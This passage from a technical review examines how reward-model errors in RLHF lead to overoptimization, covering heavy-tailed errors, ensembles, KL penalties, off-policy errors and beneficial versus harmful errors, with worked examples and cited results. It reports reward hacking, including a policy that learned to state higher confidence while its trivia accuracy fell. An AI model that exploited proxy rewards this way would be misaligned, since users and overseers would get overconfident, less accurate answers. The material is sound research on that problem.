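Averaging also doesn't turn a heavy-tailed error into a light-tailed one. Suppose the models' individual errors are independent, with P(Eᵢ > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. A very large average usually comes from one enormous error, so the chance that the average of five exceeds a high x is about 5 · P(Eᵢ > 5x), or 1/(25x³). Extreme errors become about 25 times rarer than with one model, but their probability still falls only as 1/x³. If the ensemble uses the lowest of the five scores instead, the chance falls to 1/x¹⁵, which is still heavy-tailed but negligible in practice. An ensemble can therefore delay overoptimization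 considerably without changing the result in the limit.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes and colleagues study how errors affect the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β. The policy weights each response by

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

Optimizing for the proxy therefore gives the same policy as optimizing for gold reward and then reweighting every response by exp(X/β). An error of 2 multiplies a response's weight by 7.4 if β = 1 and by 55 if β = 0.5. An error common to all responses to a prompt cancels out. The weights grow exponentially with the error, without limit, but the resulting loss of gold reward can't exceed the range of V, although the researchers describe it as growing exponentially too.

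Their formula for this loss simplifies to

loss = −Cov(V, exp(X/β)) / E(exp(X/β)),

with both terms calculated under the ideal policy for gold reward. If X is independent of V among the base policy's responses, it remains so under that policy, because the reweighting depends only on V. The covariance is then zero, and optimizing for the proxy loses no gold reward at the same β, as long as the expectation is finite. It only uses more KL divergence. A loss of gold reward at the same β would therefore be direct evidence against independence, and researchers could look for one by reweighting base-policy samples that have both scores.

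Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging more and more reward models from the same training process makes the policy converge to the one that is optimal for the process's mean score. That policy is also optimal for gold reward if the mean score is correct, but any consistent bias in the training process carries over to it. The distance from the limit shrinks as 1/√k for k models, but the constant in the bound can reach about 22,000 when scores lie between −5 and 5 and β = 1, so the theorem guarantees little for an ensemble of five. The paper includes no ensemble experiments.

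### Errors after the policy moves

Reward models often do worse on unfamiliar responses. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant reward model on English summaries and on machine translations into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% when only the prompts were translated, and 65.7% when only the summaries were. The model was also more overconfident about the translated summaries. However, translation changes responses differently from training a policy, and it may have altered which summary was better.

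*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why training the policy can have a similar effect. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so its training finds the best approximation for the responses in its data, which typically come from the base policy. Once the policy produces different responses, another approximation would be better, and training the reward model on more base-policy data would not find it.

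For example, let z be a response's length in standard deviations from the base policy's average, and suppose z is normally distributed under that policy. Let quality be V = z − z²/4, so longer responses are better up to a point. If a reward model can learn only a linear function of z, its least-squares fit to base-policy responses is U = z − 1/4. On those responses, this proxy has a correlation of 0.94 with quality and an average error of zero. The table shows what happens as the ideal policy under a KL penalty writes longer responses.

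| Average z | KL divergence | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but its average error rises from 0 to 4. Only about 4 in 100,000 of the base policy's responses have an error above 4. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward is d(√2 − d/2), which has the same form as the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. A curved relationship between one feature and quality is therefore enough to make gold reward eventually fall as KL divergence grows, even without random noise.

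A histogram of the base policy's errors would not predict this decline. The error is (z² − 1)/4, so very short and very long answers have equally large errors, but optimization moves the policy only toward the long ones. Plotting the errors against the proxy score would show the pattern if the sample included enough long answers.

Ackermann and colleagues showed the loss of accuracy directly in a toy task with two-dimensional actions instead of text. As the policy changed, the reward model became less accurate on the policy's own samples, and true reward rose and then fell. To correct this, they retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses the current policy is more likely to produce. In summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as measured with a gold reward model.

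The summarization result is weaker evidence that the errors had changed. To limit noise, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1. Much of the improvement also came from another part of the method, which measures KL divergence from a more recent policy instead of the base policy. In a single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time, training with only the KL penalty changed won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%.

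Correcting one error can also lead the policy to responses with other errors. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. As the penalty increased from zero to its highest value, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the base model's level, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. Shorter answers might also have reduced accuracy directly, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

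They also prove that a fixed test set can't reliably predict such outcomes, even if it includes every response's true quality. In their proof, the same reward model and correction produce identical test results with four base policies, but training on the corrected scores leads to a higher gold reward than training on the original scores with only two of them. This is possible because the test responses don't come from the base policy, which is usually the case in reward model benchmarks. When responses do come from the base policy, the joint distribution of U and V determines how the ideal policy will perform, although a sample rarely covers the highest scores.

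### Equal errors with opposite effects

An error's effect also depends on which response is misscored. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on reinforcement learning. A high score for a bad response is harmful because the policy may learn to produce it. A middling score for a bad response can also be harmful if the response is common, because it can stall training for a long time. Scoring a common, mediocre response too low can be beneficial.

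Their example has one best response with a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and many bad ones with −1. In their simplified model, training raises a response's log-weight at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. Suppose the mediocre response starts with a probability of 10% and the best one with 0.1%. The average reward is about −0.82, so the initial rates are 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 for the mediocre response and 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018 for the best. The policy soon produces the mediocre response almost every time. The best response is then rarer than before and has an advantage of only 0.2, so the policy barely moves toward it. If the proxy instead gives the mediocre response −1, an error of −1.8, the policy moves directly to the best response.

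Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a language model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only complete success could teach it both. However, half credit sometimes worked where the stricter reward failed.

The same error can help reinforcement learning and hurt best-of-n. With the probabilities above, best-of-10 has an expected gold reward of 0.18 if all scores are correct. If the mediocre response scores −1, it ties with the bad ones, and expected gold reward falls to −0.80.

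Moving the error to the best response reverses its effect on reinforcement learning. The best response then scores −0.8, the mediocre one still scores 0.8, and the policy settles permanently on the mediocre response. If the two responses were equally common under the base policy, a histogram of errors would look the same in both cases.
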